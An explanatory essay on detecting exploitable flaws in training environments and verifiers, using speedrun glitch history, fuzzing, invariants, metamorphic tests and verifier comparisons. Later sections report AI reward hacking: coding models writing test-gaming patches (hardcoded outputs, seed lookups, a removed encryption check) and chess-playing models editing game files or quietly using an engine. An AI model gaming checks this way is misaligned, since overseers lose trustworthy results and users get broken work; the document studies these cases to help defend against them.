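Memory tools also let hunters work backward from a useful state to a way of reaching it. In Super Mario Land 2, a glitch lets Mario enter an area where the game draws its own memory as blocks, and breaking a block changes a value in memory. A player called MUGG broke many of them and found one that makes the game jump to the credits the next time Mario enters a level. Players later found a way to dig down to that block. If a simulator allows direct edits to its state, a tester can look for states that lead to unearned reward and then search for a route to them. Many will be unreachable,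 so each state is only a possible exploit until the tester finds a sequence of normal actions that reaches it.

In *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms*, a study of glitches in four Mario games, Forward, Limmer and colleagues (2024) observe that glitch hunters mostly reverse engineer games, try to recreate isolated reports, or repeat the same actions in case something goes wrong. Hunters typically don't use fuzzing or symbolic execution. Players had long suspected that one trick in *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker* was possible, but it took years to happen by accident and more years to reproduce. A recording of the inputs would probably have helped players reproduce it sooner.

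Recordings may not replay correctly on a different setup, though. The instructions for one tool-assisted run of The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time on TASVideos require a particular emulator version and plugin, because the replay goes out of sync with any other. Written records last longer. The community site ZeldaSpeedRuns lists who found a trick, when, how much time it saved and which later trick made it obsolete.

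### Super Mario Bros., 1985 to 2026

In any%, the main speedrun category for Super Mario Bros., players may use any glitch. They also use warp zones, which the developers hid in the game, to play only 8 of its 32 levels. The record was 5:05.397 in October 2006, and Niftski lowered it by about 11 seconds, to 4:54.299, on October 31, 2026. The best time without glitches is 5:02.685, so glitches account for roughly 8 of those 11 seconds.

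| Glitch | First record with it | How players found it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong warp in World 4-2 | April 2007 | andrewg found it; method unknown | About 5 s |
| Wall jump in World 8-4 | April 2007 | Unknown; andrewg was the first to use it in runs | Part of a 5.04 s improvement |
| "Fast 4-2", a quicker wrong warp | July 2013 | Variation on the 2007 warp | 0.35 s |
| Bullet Bill glitch in World 8-2 | June 2014 | Unknown | Record fell by 0.40 s |
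| Flagpole glitch | October 2016 | Tool-assisted runs had it first; sockfolder's search program found a way for people to do it | 0.35 s per flagpole |
| Pipe clip in World 1-2 | September 2018 | Unknown | Record fell by 0.33 s |
| Faster Bullet Bill glitch | November 2020 | Kriller37 found it that year; method unknown | Record fell by 0.22 s |
| "Lightning 4-2" | September 2023 | HappyLee proposed it in 2018; KingOfJonnyBoy found another way to do it | 0.35 s |

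The second column gives the first record that used each glitch, which may have been set years after the glitch was discovered. Where players haven't published a separate figure for a glitch, the last column gives the change in the record, which also depends on how well the runner played.

The wrong warp works because the game stores the destination of pipes and vines in a single memory value, which it updates as the player moves through the level. By bumping into objects while moving backward, a runner shifts Mario 20 pixels on the screen, and a pipe then leads to the warp zone that players normally reach by a slow climb up a vine. According to Forward and colleagues, the wall jump works because the game moves Mario first and pushes him out of walls afterward. If the player presses jump while Mario's foot is inside the wall, the game detects a block beneath him and allows the jump. The soft-bodied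 creatures that vibrated across the ground in Cheney's simulator benefited from the same delay between moving and correcting.

Small improvements in Super Mario Bros. can also fail to show up in the final time. In all but the last level on the route, the game moves on only when an internal counter resets, every 21 frames (0.35 seconds). If finishing times are spread evenly over that cycle, a trick that saves five frames makes no difference to the final time in 16 of 21 cases. A search that looked only at the final time would usually discard the trick, even though adding a second five-frame trick might be enough to reach an earlier reset. The same can happen in an environment that gives reward only at the end of an episode, so a fuzzer should also record intermediate quantities, such as the frame on which Mario touches the flagpole.

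Tool-assisted players were far ahead of human runners for years:

| Date | Human record | Behind HappyLee's 2011 run (4:54.032) | Behind Maru's 2019 run (4:54.265) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | 4:59.690 | 5.66 s | – |
| April 2019 | 4:55.796 | 1.76 s | 1.53 s |
| September 2023 | 4:54.631 | 0.60 s | 0.37 s |
| October 2026 | 4:54.299 | 0.27 s | 0.03 s |

HappyLee's run presses left and right at the same time, which a normal NES controller doesn't allow, while Maru's follows the rules for human runners. Nobody has beaten either run, but people have come within two frames of Maru's time. Tool-assisted players were already using the flagpole glitch when human runners still thought it was impossible in real time. An agent that picks buttons on every frame can be as precise as a tool-assisted player, so tool-assisted records are a better guide than human ones to what it might exploit. If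 the agent can act only on every fourth frame, some of those tricks will be impossible. The fuzzer should therefore have exactly the same actions as the agent, including combinations like left and right together if the environment accepts them.

### Ocarina of Time, 1998 to 2026

In Super Mario Bros., glitches save seconds. In Ocarina of Time, a much longer game from 1998, they skip most of the game.

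| Date | Discovery | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Glitches0and0stuff finds "room duplication" | Basis of the 2024 warp |
| By April 2012 | r0bd0g and sockfolder find a warp from the first dungeon to the last | Runners finish in under 25 minutes |
| February 2015 | Players find "get item manipulation" | New any% route |
| January 2020 | Players find a way to warp to the credits | Record falls from 16:58 to 12:59 |
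| January 2024 | Dannyb finds a warp through a dungeon floor | Record falls from 12:57 to 10:53 in a category that bans the 2020 trick |
| October 2026 | Players find that a bottled item can overwrite damage values | Two bosses no longer require the usual weapons |

The 2012 exploit, which runners call Ganondoor, took players about fourteen years to find. Kotaku's *After 14 Years, Ocarina of Time Can Now be Beaten* reported a time of 25:32, which runners had already cut to under 24 minutes. A player called Swordless Link made a tool-assisted version in about a week and explained the steps in the notes on TASVideos:

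1. Use a bottle and another item in midair so that the hero, Link, plays the second item as if it were an ocarina.
2. Do this at the edge of the portal that appears after the first dungeon's boss. The player can now move Link during a scene that should carry him away.
3. Leave through a door at a precise moment in that scene. The game mixes up the two exits and loads Ganon's Castle, near the end of the story.

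The first step hardly matters on its own, and the other two involve an ordinary portal and an ordinary door. The run worked even though Swordless Link mistakenly wrote that the last cutscene the player had watched determined the destination. As a reader pointed out in the replies, the destination depends on the door and on the cutscene that should have followed the portal, while the last cutscene watched affects what plays afterward and whether the game crashes.

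Kotaku Australia explains that players first used the 2020 trick, under the name "stale reference manipulation", to change the contents of treasure chests. It lets them overwrite values in the game's memory. Players worked out on January 3 what a warp to the credits would require, and by February 1 runners had finished the game in less than ten minutes (Crombie, 2020, *Ocarina of Time Beaten in Under 10 Minutes*).

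The 2024 warp took longest to develop. Scott (2024), in *Pure Luck (and Glitch Hunting) Shaves Minutes off the Most Competitive Ocarina*, traces it to a 2017 video in which Dannyb duplicated a room many times and the game crashed at one spot on a bridge. Nobody could explain the crash for years. It happened because each duplication loaded more solid objects, until their collision data overflowed its buffer and corrupted the data for the rest of the scene. With the right objects in the right order, part of the floor becomes an exit to Ganon's Castle. Dannyb found such an exit by accident in January 2024. Another glitch hunter, Natalyahasdied, explained the corruption, and a third, MrCheeze, worked out the values for every exit.

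A fuzzer that kept only its highest-scoring finds would have discarded the midair bottle trick, the altered treasure chests and the crash. Testing small flaws like these in combination takes relatively little compute. Forty flaws give 1,560 ordered pairs and 59,280 ordered triples, which a fast simulator can try from saved states, although each combination may also require exact timing.

The long waits are harder to interpret. New glitches seem less likely in a heavily researched game, since each further discovery usually takes more searching, but they can still turn up. In *Finding Glitches*, another TASVideos thread, one participant thinks they are very unlikely in the first Pokémon games because players have researched them so heavily. Ocarina of Time is one of the most studied games in existence, yet hunters missed a glitch in it for 28 years. GamesRadar+'s *After 28 years, new Zelda*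 describes this October 2026 glitch as using a bottled item just as the area in which an attack does damage disappears, an overlap of two mechanics of the kind hunters test.

### Random inputs in Pulseman

At least one player tried fuzzing nearly twenty years ago. In the TASVideos thread *fuzz testing for finding glitches*, IdeaMagnate describes filling a file with random data after a request for one to test a movie editor. Out of curiosity, IdeaMagnate played the file from a saved state in Pulseman, a Sega Genesis platform game. Very soon the character jumped through a diagonal surface in a way IdeaMagnate hadn't thought possible.

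IdeaMagnate then modified an emulator to press each button with a chosen probability for a chosen number of frames. This simple black-box fuzzer found the first half of a known movement glitch and a new one that lets the character jump about 16 pixels higher than normal. An emulator developer replied that they had already used something similar and linked to a thread about a slightly less random version. IdeaMagnate answered that the fuzzer was very easy to implement and worked well as a source of inputs for a bot.

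The thread probably dates from before May 18, 2007, when TASVideos (2007) published IdeaMagnate's run of the game. According to the run's notes, fuzzing had revealed that the character could fall through diagonal floors, and further play then showed that he could very occasionally fall through thin flat floors too. To do this on demand, IdeaMagnate wrote a bot but couldn't find the character's position in memory. Another player, Nitsuja, pointed out the values, which were hard to find because each coordinate was the sum of two numbers. The bot then took about half a day to settle on the fastest version of each fall. For the section with the falls, IdeaMagnate estimates at least 10 million attempts over several weeks. Over three weeks, 10 million attempts would be five or six per second on a laptop.

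Random input was therefore enough to show that the floors were faulty, but exploiting them precisely took feedback on the game's state and millions of attempts. A developer who only wants to know whether a flaw exists has the easier task. But this is one player's account of one game. The player doesn't say how many random frames produced nothing, and someone still had to watch the screen and recognize an impossible jump.

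The bot also found another bug a couple of times, but each time the frame counter went back to zero and the emulator overwrote the inputs that had led to it. A fuzzer should save its inputs somewhere the environment can't modify. Hunters' recordings can also be starting inputs for newer fuzzers, such as Open Privacy's *nesfuzz*, which mutates tool-assisted runs.

### Kinds of glitches

Researchers have classified game bugs in several ways. In *What went wrong*, Lewis, Whitehead and Wardrip-Fruin (2010) divided them into those that unfold over time and those visible at a single moment. They worked mainly from gameplay videos and articles about players' complaints. *We'll Fix It in Post* (2021), a study of patch notes, argues that these sources miss subtler bugs. In *Know Your Bugs*, Coppola, Fulcini and Strada (2024) list 26 kinds of issue from research on automated game testing. *Automating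 Speedrun Routing* (2021) adopts a distinction from work on speedrunning between making the best use of intended mechanics and exploiting programming errors.

For a tester, the most useful classification is the one by Forward and colleagues, because it looks for the programming weakness behind each glitch. They took 237 glitches from a fan wiki and matched them to standard categories of software weakness:

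| Kind of weakness | Super Mario Bros. (1985) | Super Mario 64 (1996) | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and leftover state | 9 (28%) | 62 (54%) | 107 (45%) |
| Handling of unusual situations | 4 (12%) | 25 (22%) | 46 (19%) |
| Unchecked input and numbers | 16 (50%) | 6 (5%) | 42 (18%) |
| Badly placed boundaries | 1 (3%) | 16 (14%) | 20 (8%) |

The researchers suggest that more experienced programmers and better tools reduced the simple numeric errors, while larger games created more ways for state to go wrong. Incomplete cleanup was the most common single weakness, with 32 glitches. For example, if Mario dies on a vine in one level of Super Mario Bros., he can restart the level climbing a vine that isn't there. A training environment that failed to clear a flag between episodes would have the same fault. Testers can check for this by interrupting episodes at awkward moments,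 resetting, and comparing the state with that of a fresh start.

Seventeen glitches in Super Mario 64 involve a check that is out of date by the time the game acts on it. When Mario puts down a rabbit he is carrying, the game moves him back a few pixels without checking his position again, which can push him through a locked door.

The classification is limited because the researchers judged causes from what happens on screen, not from the source code, and lacked the skill to reproduce the Super Mario 64 glitches themselves. They also found seven weaknesses missing from the standard catalogue, including bad boundaries, so a checklist from ordinary software security would miss some of what matters in a simulator. They attribute much of the odd behavior to games being built to keep running where other software would refuse an action or crash.

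### Categories and patches

Speedrunners keep the rules of a competition separate from what the game permits. *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (2025) lists categories such as any%, 100%, runs without glitches and runs without one particular glitch. Categories can depart from the designers' intentions. The "warpless" category in Super Mario Bros. bans the warp zones that the developers put in but allows the wall jump, which they presumably didn't plan. For Ocarina of Time, ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Defeat Ganon (Classic Kak) (Beginner)* describes a category that limits runners to the any% route from before February 5, 2015, when players found get item manipulation.

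The rules can also change while the game stays the same. From October 2025, Super Mario Bros. players could switch controllers during a run. They later voted to ban this, then reversed the ban in July 2026. A training environment has no moderators unless its developers add them, so its reward works like any%, and anything the program permits can count. Designers who want glitchless runs have to write rules against glitches into the environment.

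Developers can patch a game instead. Nintendo's Switch 2 remake of Ocarina of Time gave glitch hunters new code to search, and by November 9 players could beat one late dungeon as child Link, according to Grayson (2026) in *Inject Ocarina Of Time Remake Speedruns Straight Into My Veins*. Version 1.1.2 then removed several glitches, including an infinite jump and a way to hover forever, according to Gaming Reinvented's *Ocarina of Time Remake Update Fixes Speedrun Tech* (2026). The update broke every existing speedrun route, but players could still escape from a treasure chest minigame and use a potion seller to clip through walls. Gaming Reinvented's *Ocarina of Time Update Patches More Speedrun Tech* (2026) reports that version 1.1.3 removed the minigame escape on December 1. By December 4 players were looking for new glitches, according to Sanz (2026) in *Los speedrunners de Zelda Ocarina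 of Time, en pie de guerra*.

Neither set of patch notes names the glitches the update removed. Players discovered the changes by retrying old tricks, much as a developer runs regression tests. Patches can also fail. *We'll Fix It in Post* found that patch notes for the online game Warframe listed the same fix in August and September 2019, so the first attempt apparently hadn't worked.

### How well the methods transfer

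Glitch hunters want to save time and have little reason to report other bugs. In one version of Super Mario Bros., controller inputs alone can reprogram the game. The inputs are too precise for people to perform and save no time in any speedrun, so runners treat the bug as a curiosity, though a security tester would rank it first. A speedrunners' catalogue may therefore omit bugs that yield points, extra lives or unlimited resources, and an agent rewarded for score could exploit any of them. Developers can use the hunters' approach to look for bugs that increase reward instead of bugs that save time.

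The number of people is harder to replace. More than 2,000 people have submitted runs of Super Mario Bros., and 1,135 had run the main Ocarina of Time category by early 2024. Most are runners rather than hunters, but they play the game for thousands of hours and notice when something odd happens. A small team building an environment can make up for lost playing time with compute, since a simulator can run many copies faster than real time. It can't as easily replace the person who sees why an old crash matters. Language models that read code may help, as they already have with the verifiers of terminal tasks.

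The most serious difference is that hunters usually work on a fixed release. They can refuse updates, and they often choose the version or console where a glitch works best. Training environments may change every week, and agents train on whichever version the developers give them. After a change, an old recording can fail even though the flaw is still there. Suppose the grid game's designers move the wall and its door one column to the right. The recorded exploit, three dashes to the right, now fails because the second dash would land on the wall. A tester who only replays the recording would conclude that the bug was gone, but an agent can still reach the treasure without the key by taking one step, dashing twice and taking another step.

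After each change, developers should therefore replay known exploits and then fuzz around them, varying the starting position, the timing and a few of the actions. This takes far less compute than a new search of the whole environment. Developers still need a broader search when they add new code, because old recordings can't cover mechanics added later.

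## Deciding what counts as an exploit

A fuzzer can report an exploit only if its oracle detects one, and for many programs a good oracle is hard to write. Testers call this the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, a tester must know independently that 1900 was not a leap year to judge the answer. To judge a simulator's output, the tester would need to know where every body ends up after a collision, but people run simulators to get that information. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) lists simulators among the programs that testers sometimes call "untestable" for this reason.

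Most fuzzing avoids the problem by looking for crashes. A fuzzer connects to the code it tests through a small program called a fuzz driver. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (Qian, Yang et al., 2026) inspected 1,068 of these drivers from Google's OSS-Fuzz service and found that 63.9 percent relied on crashes alone, while only 18.9 percent checked whether the tested code worked correctly. A driver that detects only crashes would miss almost every exploit described so far.

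Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would cite to defend an oracle's verdict, which is a useful question for each option below. The answer might be a written specification, a second implementation or a person's judgment, and the verdict deserves no more trust than that source.

### Invariants

An invariant is a condition that must hold throughout every run. Take a simulated ball with a mass of 1 kg that falls from a height of 1 meter onto a perfectly elastic floor, with gravity at 9.8 m/s². Its energy is

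E = mgh + ½mv²

where h is its height and v its speed. E starts at 9.8 joules, and since nothing pushes the ball, it should never rise above that.

Suppose the simulator calculates free fall exactly but checks for contact only at the end of each 0.01-second step. If the ball is below the floor, the simulator puts it back on the surface and reverses its velocity. The ball should hit the floor after 0.452 seconds, but the simulator detects the contact only at 0.46 seconds, when the ball has fallen 1.037 meters and is moving at 4.508 m/s. The ball leaves the surface at that speed, with ½ × 1 × 4.508² = 10.16 joules of kinetic energy. The simulator has added 0.36 joules, or 3.7 percent, so the ball will rise higher than where it started.

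| Check | Limit | Value in this run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 9.90 J (1% tolerance) | 10.16 J after the bounce | Fails |
| Penetration depth | 1 cm | 3.7 cm, then 0 after the correction | Fails only if the tester reads the position before the correction |
| Height | 1.01 m | 1.037 m at the top of the rebound | Fails, about half a second later |

The tolerance allows for rounding, but an agent can exploit small gains by repeating them. If a simulator added 0.5 percent to a ball's energy at each bounce, every bounce would pass a 1 percent limit, yet after 100 bounces the ball would have 65 percent more energy. The tester should therefore compare the energy with its value at the start of the episode rather than before the last bounce.

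Agents push things, so in most environments the energy limit has to rise by the work the agent does, which is force times distance. When the hide-and-seek agents surfed on boxes, the force that moved each agent also supplied the energy, so an energy check would have missed the exploit. A momentum check would have flagged every ordinary step they took, because the simulator leaves out the opposite force on the ground. A narrower rule would work, such as forbidding an agent to propel a box it is standing on, but few designers would think of it before seeing an agent surf.

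Fuzzers for robots already use checks of this sort. According to *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, RoboFuzz can look for violations of domain-specific invariants and real-world constraints, and RVFuzzer changes a vehicle's control parameters and watches for unstable motion. These rules can catch unsafe driving, but they won't flag a robot that drives safely and collects reward for something it didn't do, so the tester also needs rules about the task, like the grid game's rule about the key.

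### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test compares two runs whose results should be related in a known way, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct result of either. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, argues that each such relation is in effect a partial specification, and describes using the idea to test compilers for shaders, the small programs that draw images on graphics chips. Shading languages deliberately leave the precision of arithmetic open, so a shader has no single correct image. Donaldson's tool GraphicsFuzz randomly rewrites a shader in ways that shouldn't change the image, then runs the original and the rewrite on the same device. A small difference between the images may come from rounding, but a large one points to a compiler bug. The tool found bugs in every combination of graphics chip and driver that Donaldson and colleagues tested.

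For a simulator, the most useful relation is probably that a smaller time step shouldn't change the outcome much. With half the time step, the ball above rises to 1.014 meters instead of 1.037, and with a tenth of the time step it rises to 1.001. If there is an agent, a tester who halves the time step has to hold each action for twice as many steps, so that the action lasts the same length of time.

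One comparison isn't enough. If the ball reached the floor between 0.455 and 0.46 seconds, the simulator would detect the contact at 0.46 seconds with either time step, and both runs would produce the same wrong bounce. Varying the drop height solves this. Chaotic scenes are harder to test because tiny differences grow until even correct runs differ. If differences double every tenth of a second, a micrometer becomes a millimeter after one second and a meter after two. The tester should compare short stretches of such scenes or compare totals like energy.

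Another test mirrors the scene and the actions, then checks that the result is mirrored too. This can expose code that depends on direction or on the order in which it handles objects. It misses symmetrical bugs. In the grid game, for example, an agent can dash through both the original wall and the mirrored one, so the results match.

A better relation for the grid game is that two single steps should lead to the same cell as a successful dash in the same direction. From the third column, a dash to the right lands in the fifth, while two single steps leave the agent stuck at the wall. This relation catches the bug without any rule about keys or treasure, and a tester could think of it without suspecting a bug in the wall.

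Verifiers have their own metamorphic relations. Renaming the variables in a correct program shouldn't make it fail, and padding a rejected answer with irrelevant text shouldn't make it pass. Code-like strings fooled the Gaia2 judge during training. The padding test might have exposed this weakness, but only if the tester had padded answers with similar strings.

### Fuzzing physics engines

*PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) uses a relation from physics to test whole simulation engines: Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Taichi and Nimble. Besides predicting motion, these engines calculate gradients, which training algorithms use to work out how a change to the starting state (the positions and velocities of all bodies) would affect the final one. The test relies on the fact that, without friction or chaos, two different starting states can't lead to the same final state under the same forces.

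1. Run the engine from a valid starting state and record the final state.
2. Shift the starting state slightly at random and run the engine again.
3. Use the engine's own gradients to adjust the shifted start until the final states match.
4. If the final states never match, report an error in the gradients. If they match but the starting states are still clearly different, report an error in the motion.

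Xiao and colleagues ran 10,000 inputs in each of eight scenarios, such as balls bouncing between walls and a factory robot arm. Of the 80,000 inputs, 5,932 (7.4 percent) triggered an error, and more than 20 others caused crashes. There are far fewer separate bugs. By publication, the researchers had traced seven with the developers' help, and two had fixes.

Two of the bugs affect motion and could matter to an agent. Brax modeled contact only at the end of each time step, as in the example of the ball. A Brax user had independently run into this problem after getting poor training results. Nimble applied impulses twice when several objects collided at the same moment. Xiao and colleagues call this doubled momentum, but a momentum check might not catch every such error. Suppose a ball moving at 2 m/s hits an identical ball at rest. They should leave at 0 and 2 m/s. If the engine doubles the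 equal and opposite impulses, they leave at −2 and 4 m/s. The total momentum is still correct, but the energy is five times what it should be.

The bugs described for Taichi and Warp corrupted gradients. Such bugs matter less for exploits because most reinforcement learning agents learn from the reward and don't use the simulator's gradients.

PhyFu needs hand-set thresholds for when two states count as the same or different. Of the flagged inputs, 341 (5.7 percent) showed no clear pattern of error, and the researchers treat them as possible false alarms. They found that more than 70 percent of randomly generated starting states for the robot arm were physically impossible, for example with the palm inside a hard surface. Brax simulated these states without a warning. PhyFu therefore collects its starting states by running the engine forward from a state known to be valid. An environment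 fuzzer can avoid impossible starting states in the same way.

Friction is the larger limit. Walking robots and agents that push boxes depend on it, so testers of those environments would have to fall back on checks like energy and time steps.

### Comparing two simulators or two verifiers

Two simulators can produce different results for the same scene without a bug in either one. They may use different equations for the same elastic material, and they solve their equations in different ways. For example, one common method gradually removes energy from a system, while another preserves it. Erez, Tassa and Todorov's *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* describes software that sets up one model in five physics engines, so the comparison is technically possible. Xiao and colleagues tried this kind of differential testing in a preliminary study and decided against it.

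Agreement between engines isn't strong evidence that a strategy is legitimate either, because engines can share a flaw. Brax's developers called its contact problem "definitely one of the big problems plaguing most simulators". Two engines that check for contact only at the end of a step could both produce the same impossible bounce. It makes more sense to compare coarse outcomes, such as whether the robot got over the wall, and to look closely at any strategy that earns a high reward in only one engine.

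Verifiers are easier to compare because each returns a simple verdict. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) paired strict verifiers with loose ones containing planted bugs for three kinds of task: arithmetic, short Python programs, and JSON tool calls. The loose math verifier accepted an answer if the first number in the text was right. The loose JSON verifier checked that the required fields were present but ignored their values. The loose code verifier ran only the visible tests and accepted a program that just printed the expected text.

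The fuzzer then altered answers in ways Ray had chosen, such as writing the right number and contradicting it in the final line. Each altered answer therefore came with a label for whether it was correct. Any altered answer that the loose verifier accepted and the strict one rejected was a candidate exploit.

| Verifier | Incorrect answers in each run | Share the loose verifier accepted | Share the strict verifier accepted |
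|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 120 | 0.832 | 0 |
| JSON tool calls | 500 | 0.869 | 0 |
| Code | 100 | 0.557 | 0 |

These are averages over ten runs. They don't estimate how often real verifiers fail, because Ray planted the bugs and designed the alterations to hit bugs of those kinds. The zeros also apply only to the generated cases. Rewording the alterations made little difference. After one round in which the fuzzer kept its successes and mutated them further, every case was an exploit.

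Ray also measured which repairs removed the most errors. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the math verifier's errors from 100 to 28 out of 120. Adding a check for contradictory answers removed none of the remaining errors, and a tighter numerical comparison then removed them all. For JSON, checking the values of the arguments removed the most errors, cutting them from 374 to 187 out of 500.

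To see what an optimizer would do with the bugs, Ray ran a simple search that kept and mutated high-scoring answers. When the search used the loose math verifier as its reward, the average reward reached 0.967, but the strict verifier accepted only 15.4% of the answers. When the search used the strict verifier instead, the average reward was lower, at 0.762, but about five times as many answers were correct (76.2%).

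In 100 trials for each task, a search with access only to the reward found an exploit within two queries in 94 math trials and 98 JSON trials, and within four queries in every trial. The search was this fast mostly because it drew from a fixed pool of answer templates. If about three quarters of the pool were exploits, two random picks would include at least one exploit 94 percent of the time. A language model writing its own answers could need far more attempts, but Ray did not train a language model.

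Ray tested math-verify, an existing open-source checker, without modifying it. It accepted 10 of 60 incorrect answers. These were the 10 "partial answers", which contain the right value somewhere in the prose but don't mark it as the final answer. A stricter checker based on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60. Both checkers accepted all 40 correct answers, although Ray warns that a strict verifier can reject valid formats. Whether the partial answers are errors depends on the task. They break Ray's rule that the final answer must be marked, but a designer who never imposed that rule might accept them.

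Ray also tested a JSON checker, which rejected all 80 bad cases only because it could not parse any of them. Counting rejections alone would have given it a perfect score.

Differential testing of verifiers misses an exploit when both versions have the same gap. Suppose a loose verifier for sorting checks that the output is in order, and a strict one also checks its length. Only the strict one rejects the empty list that GenProg returned, so comparing them reveals that exploit, but both accept a list of zeros of the right length.

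### Checking against a reference solution

Many tasks come with a solution known to be good. In a game, designers can record an intended playthrough and flag any run that scores higher. This would catch the exploit in the grid game, but not in the version with a 5-point bonus for the key, because there the intended route scores more than the exploit.

For coding tasks, a tester can compare behavior as well as scores. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, and each task includes the fix that the project adopted. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write patches that pass a task's tests without solving the problem. Another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran the script on both the patch and the project's fix. Rajan counted a task as hackable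 if a passing patch behaved differently from the project's fix on at least one input.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks (of 49) | Hackable on an input that the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. The tests were the same throughout, so the rates depend heavily on the attacker. In the first two rows the attacker saw up to 30 lines of the reference fix, which an agent in training normally wouldn't. The sample is small and covers only two projects, Astropy and Django.

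Some of the patches were blatant exploits. One changed its behavior only when running inside either of two particular test functions. Another ignored the contents of its input and always returned the text the test expected.

Running patches against the reference also showed that many supposed exploits were correct fixes. When Sonnet 5.5 did not see the reference fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" (31 percent) were the reference fix. The attacker labeled one of them a "minimal true fix". When a bug is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct one, and the model may also have remembered some fixes from its training data. Sonnet 4 had passing patches on 14 tasks, but on three of them only the correct fix passed. Without the check, its exploit rate would have been 28.6 percent.

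The comparison can also flag correct solutions, because a different solution isn't necessarily wrong. Rajan read Sonnet 4's passing patches and found genuine hacks on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3 percent), fewer than the 11 that the comparison flagged. The comparison can also miss a real difference when it uses only a handful of inputs.

Rajan then applied the method to data that had already trained a model. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, learned from 5,016 recorded attempts at coding tasks, which its developers had kept because they passed the tests. Rajan checked 873 whose patches differed in text from the reference fix:

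- 530 (60.7 percent) behaved differently from the reference on some input.
- 169 (19.4 percent) did so on an input that the task description covers.
- 60 (6.9 percent) were wrong fixes, in the judgment of a language model that reviewed the 169. Most of the others were harmless, such as results in a different order.

Other model reviews put the share of wrong fixes between 6.4 and 10.5 percent. In R2E-Gym, another public training set, it was 5.4 percent, and in a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces it was 2.3 percent. No person labeled any of these cases. One of the wrong fixes checked for the random seeds used in the tests and looked up the answers in a table. Another removed the check that a login service was using an encrypted connection. These fixes came from recorded attempts at the tasks, so the tests had selected wrong behavior for training even though no one was trying to break them.

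If a task has a reference solution, its verifier can also be tested without a language model, by corrupting the correct output and checking whether the verifier still accepts it. Rajan corrupted correct outputs for 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science in 780 known ways (adding noise, shuffling rows, inserting invalid values) and submitted them to the tasks' own verifiers. Five verifiers accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks to results whose main values were not numbers. Rajan had also told an agent to search for shortcuts, but it scored zero on all 61 tasks it finished, including four of the five with these faulty verifiers, so corrupting correct outputs found weaknesses that the agent missed.

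### Human and model judges

If no rule or reference exists, a person can watch the run. That is how researchers discovered that StarCraft II's built-in AI was doing the fighting for their agents. But a fuzzer may produce millions of runs, so developers may want a model to review them instead.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, tested how well models detect physics failures in video. They collected 1,000 clips from games, half of them showing physics failures, and sorted the failures into 17 categories. Objects floating, rising or falling late accounted for 40 percent of the failures, and objects passing through each other for 13.2 percent. Most of the failures came from YouTube and Reddit, so spectacular ones are probably overrepresented. The best method, which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, classified 69.2 percent of the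 clips correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The method caught 62 percent of the failures and wrongly flagged about 24 percent of the normal clips, which would make it almost useless in a fuzzing campaign, where most runs are normal. If one clip in 1,000 showed a failure, then among 100,000 clips it would flag about 62 real failures and 23,800 normal runs. Newer models would surely do better, but even a judge that wrongly flagged only 1 percent of normal runs would produce about 1,000 false alarms. It makes more sense to run automatic checks that take little compute on everything, and give a judge only the runs they flag plus a random sample of the rest.

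Mughal and Bilal point out that the term "LLM as a judge" describes how a verdict is produced but gives no reason to believe it. A judge that applies a written rule to a log of the game's state is easier to check than one that assesses whether a video looks right. A program should decide whenever it can. When Rajan ran the tests that a model judge had approved as repairs, about half of the checkable verdicts were wrong.

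### The dispute over intent

Knowing exactly what happened doesn't settle whether the designers object to it. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) argues that engineers may disagree about what behavior is correct, so it is unreasonable to assume, as software testers often do, that a program has a single correct oracle. In practice, the paper leaves the decision to whoever wrote the change under test.

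Some unintended solutions are improvements. In 15 of the harmless cases from SWE-agent-LM's training data, the model's patch followed the task description more closely than the reference fix did. An oracle that treated every departure from the reference as a fault would have rejected these patches. Box surfing is harder to classify because it depended on unrealistic physics, but the researchers still counted it as a strategy.

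The standard example in this argument is a chess experiment from *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, in which Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told language models to win against a chess engine. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 often hacked the benchmark by default, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play wouldn't work. Critics replied that editing a game file isn't always cheating, particularly if nobody has ruled it out.

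Hoang repeated a later chess experiment with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in November 2026 (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, 2026). According to the prompt, the test measured "your ability to play chess" and only a win would score. Astra used the chess engine Stockfish in all 20 games, won 19, drew one and never mentioned the engine in its final output. Hoang thought that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. When Hoang linked a file that defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, Astra didn't use the engine in any of five games and lost them all.

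Hoang then tried 41 versions of the prompt, none of which prohibited engines, to find the shortest effective change. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten. Hoang concludes that researchers should distinguish failing to infer an unstated rule from knowingly breaking a stated one, and should set up environments that make the two easy to tell apart.

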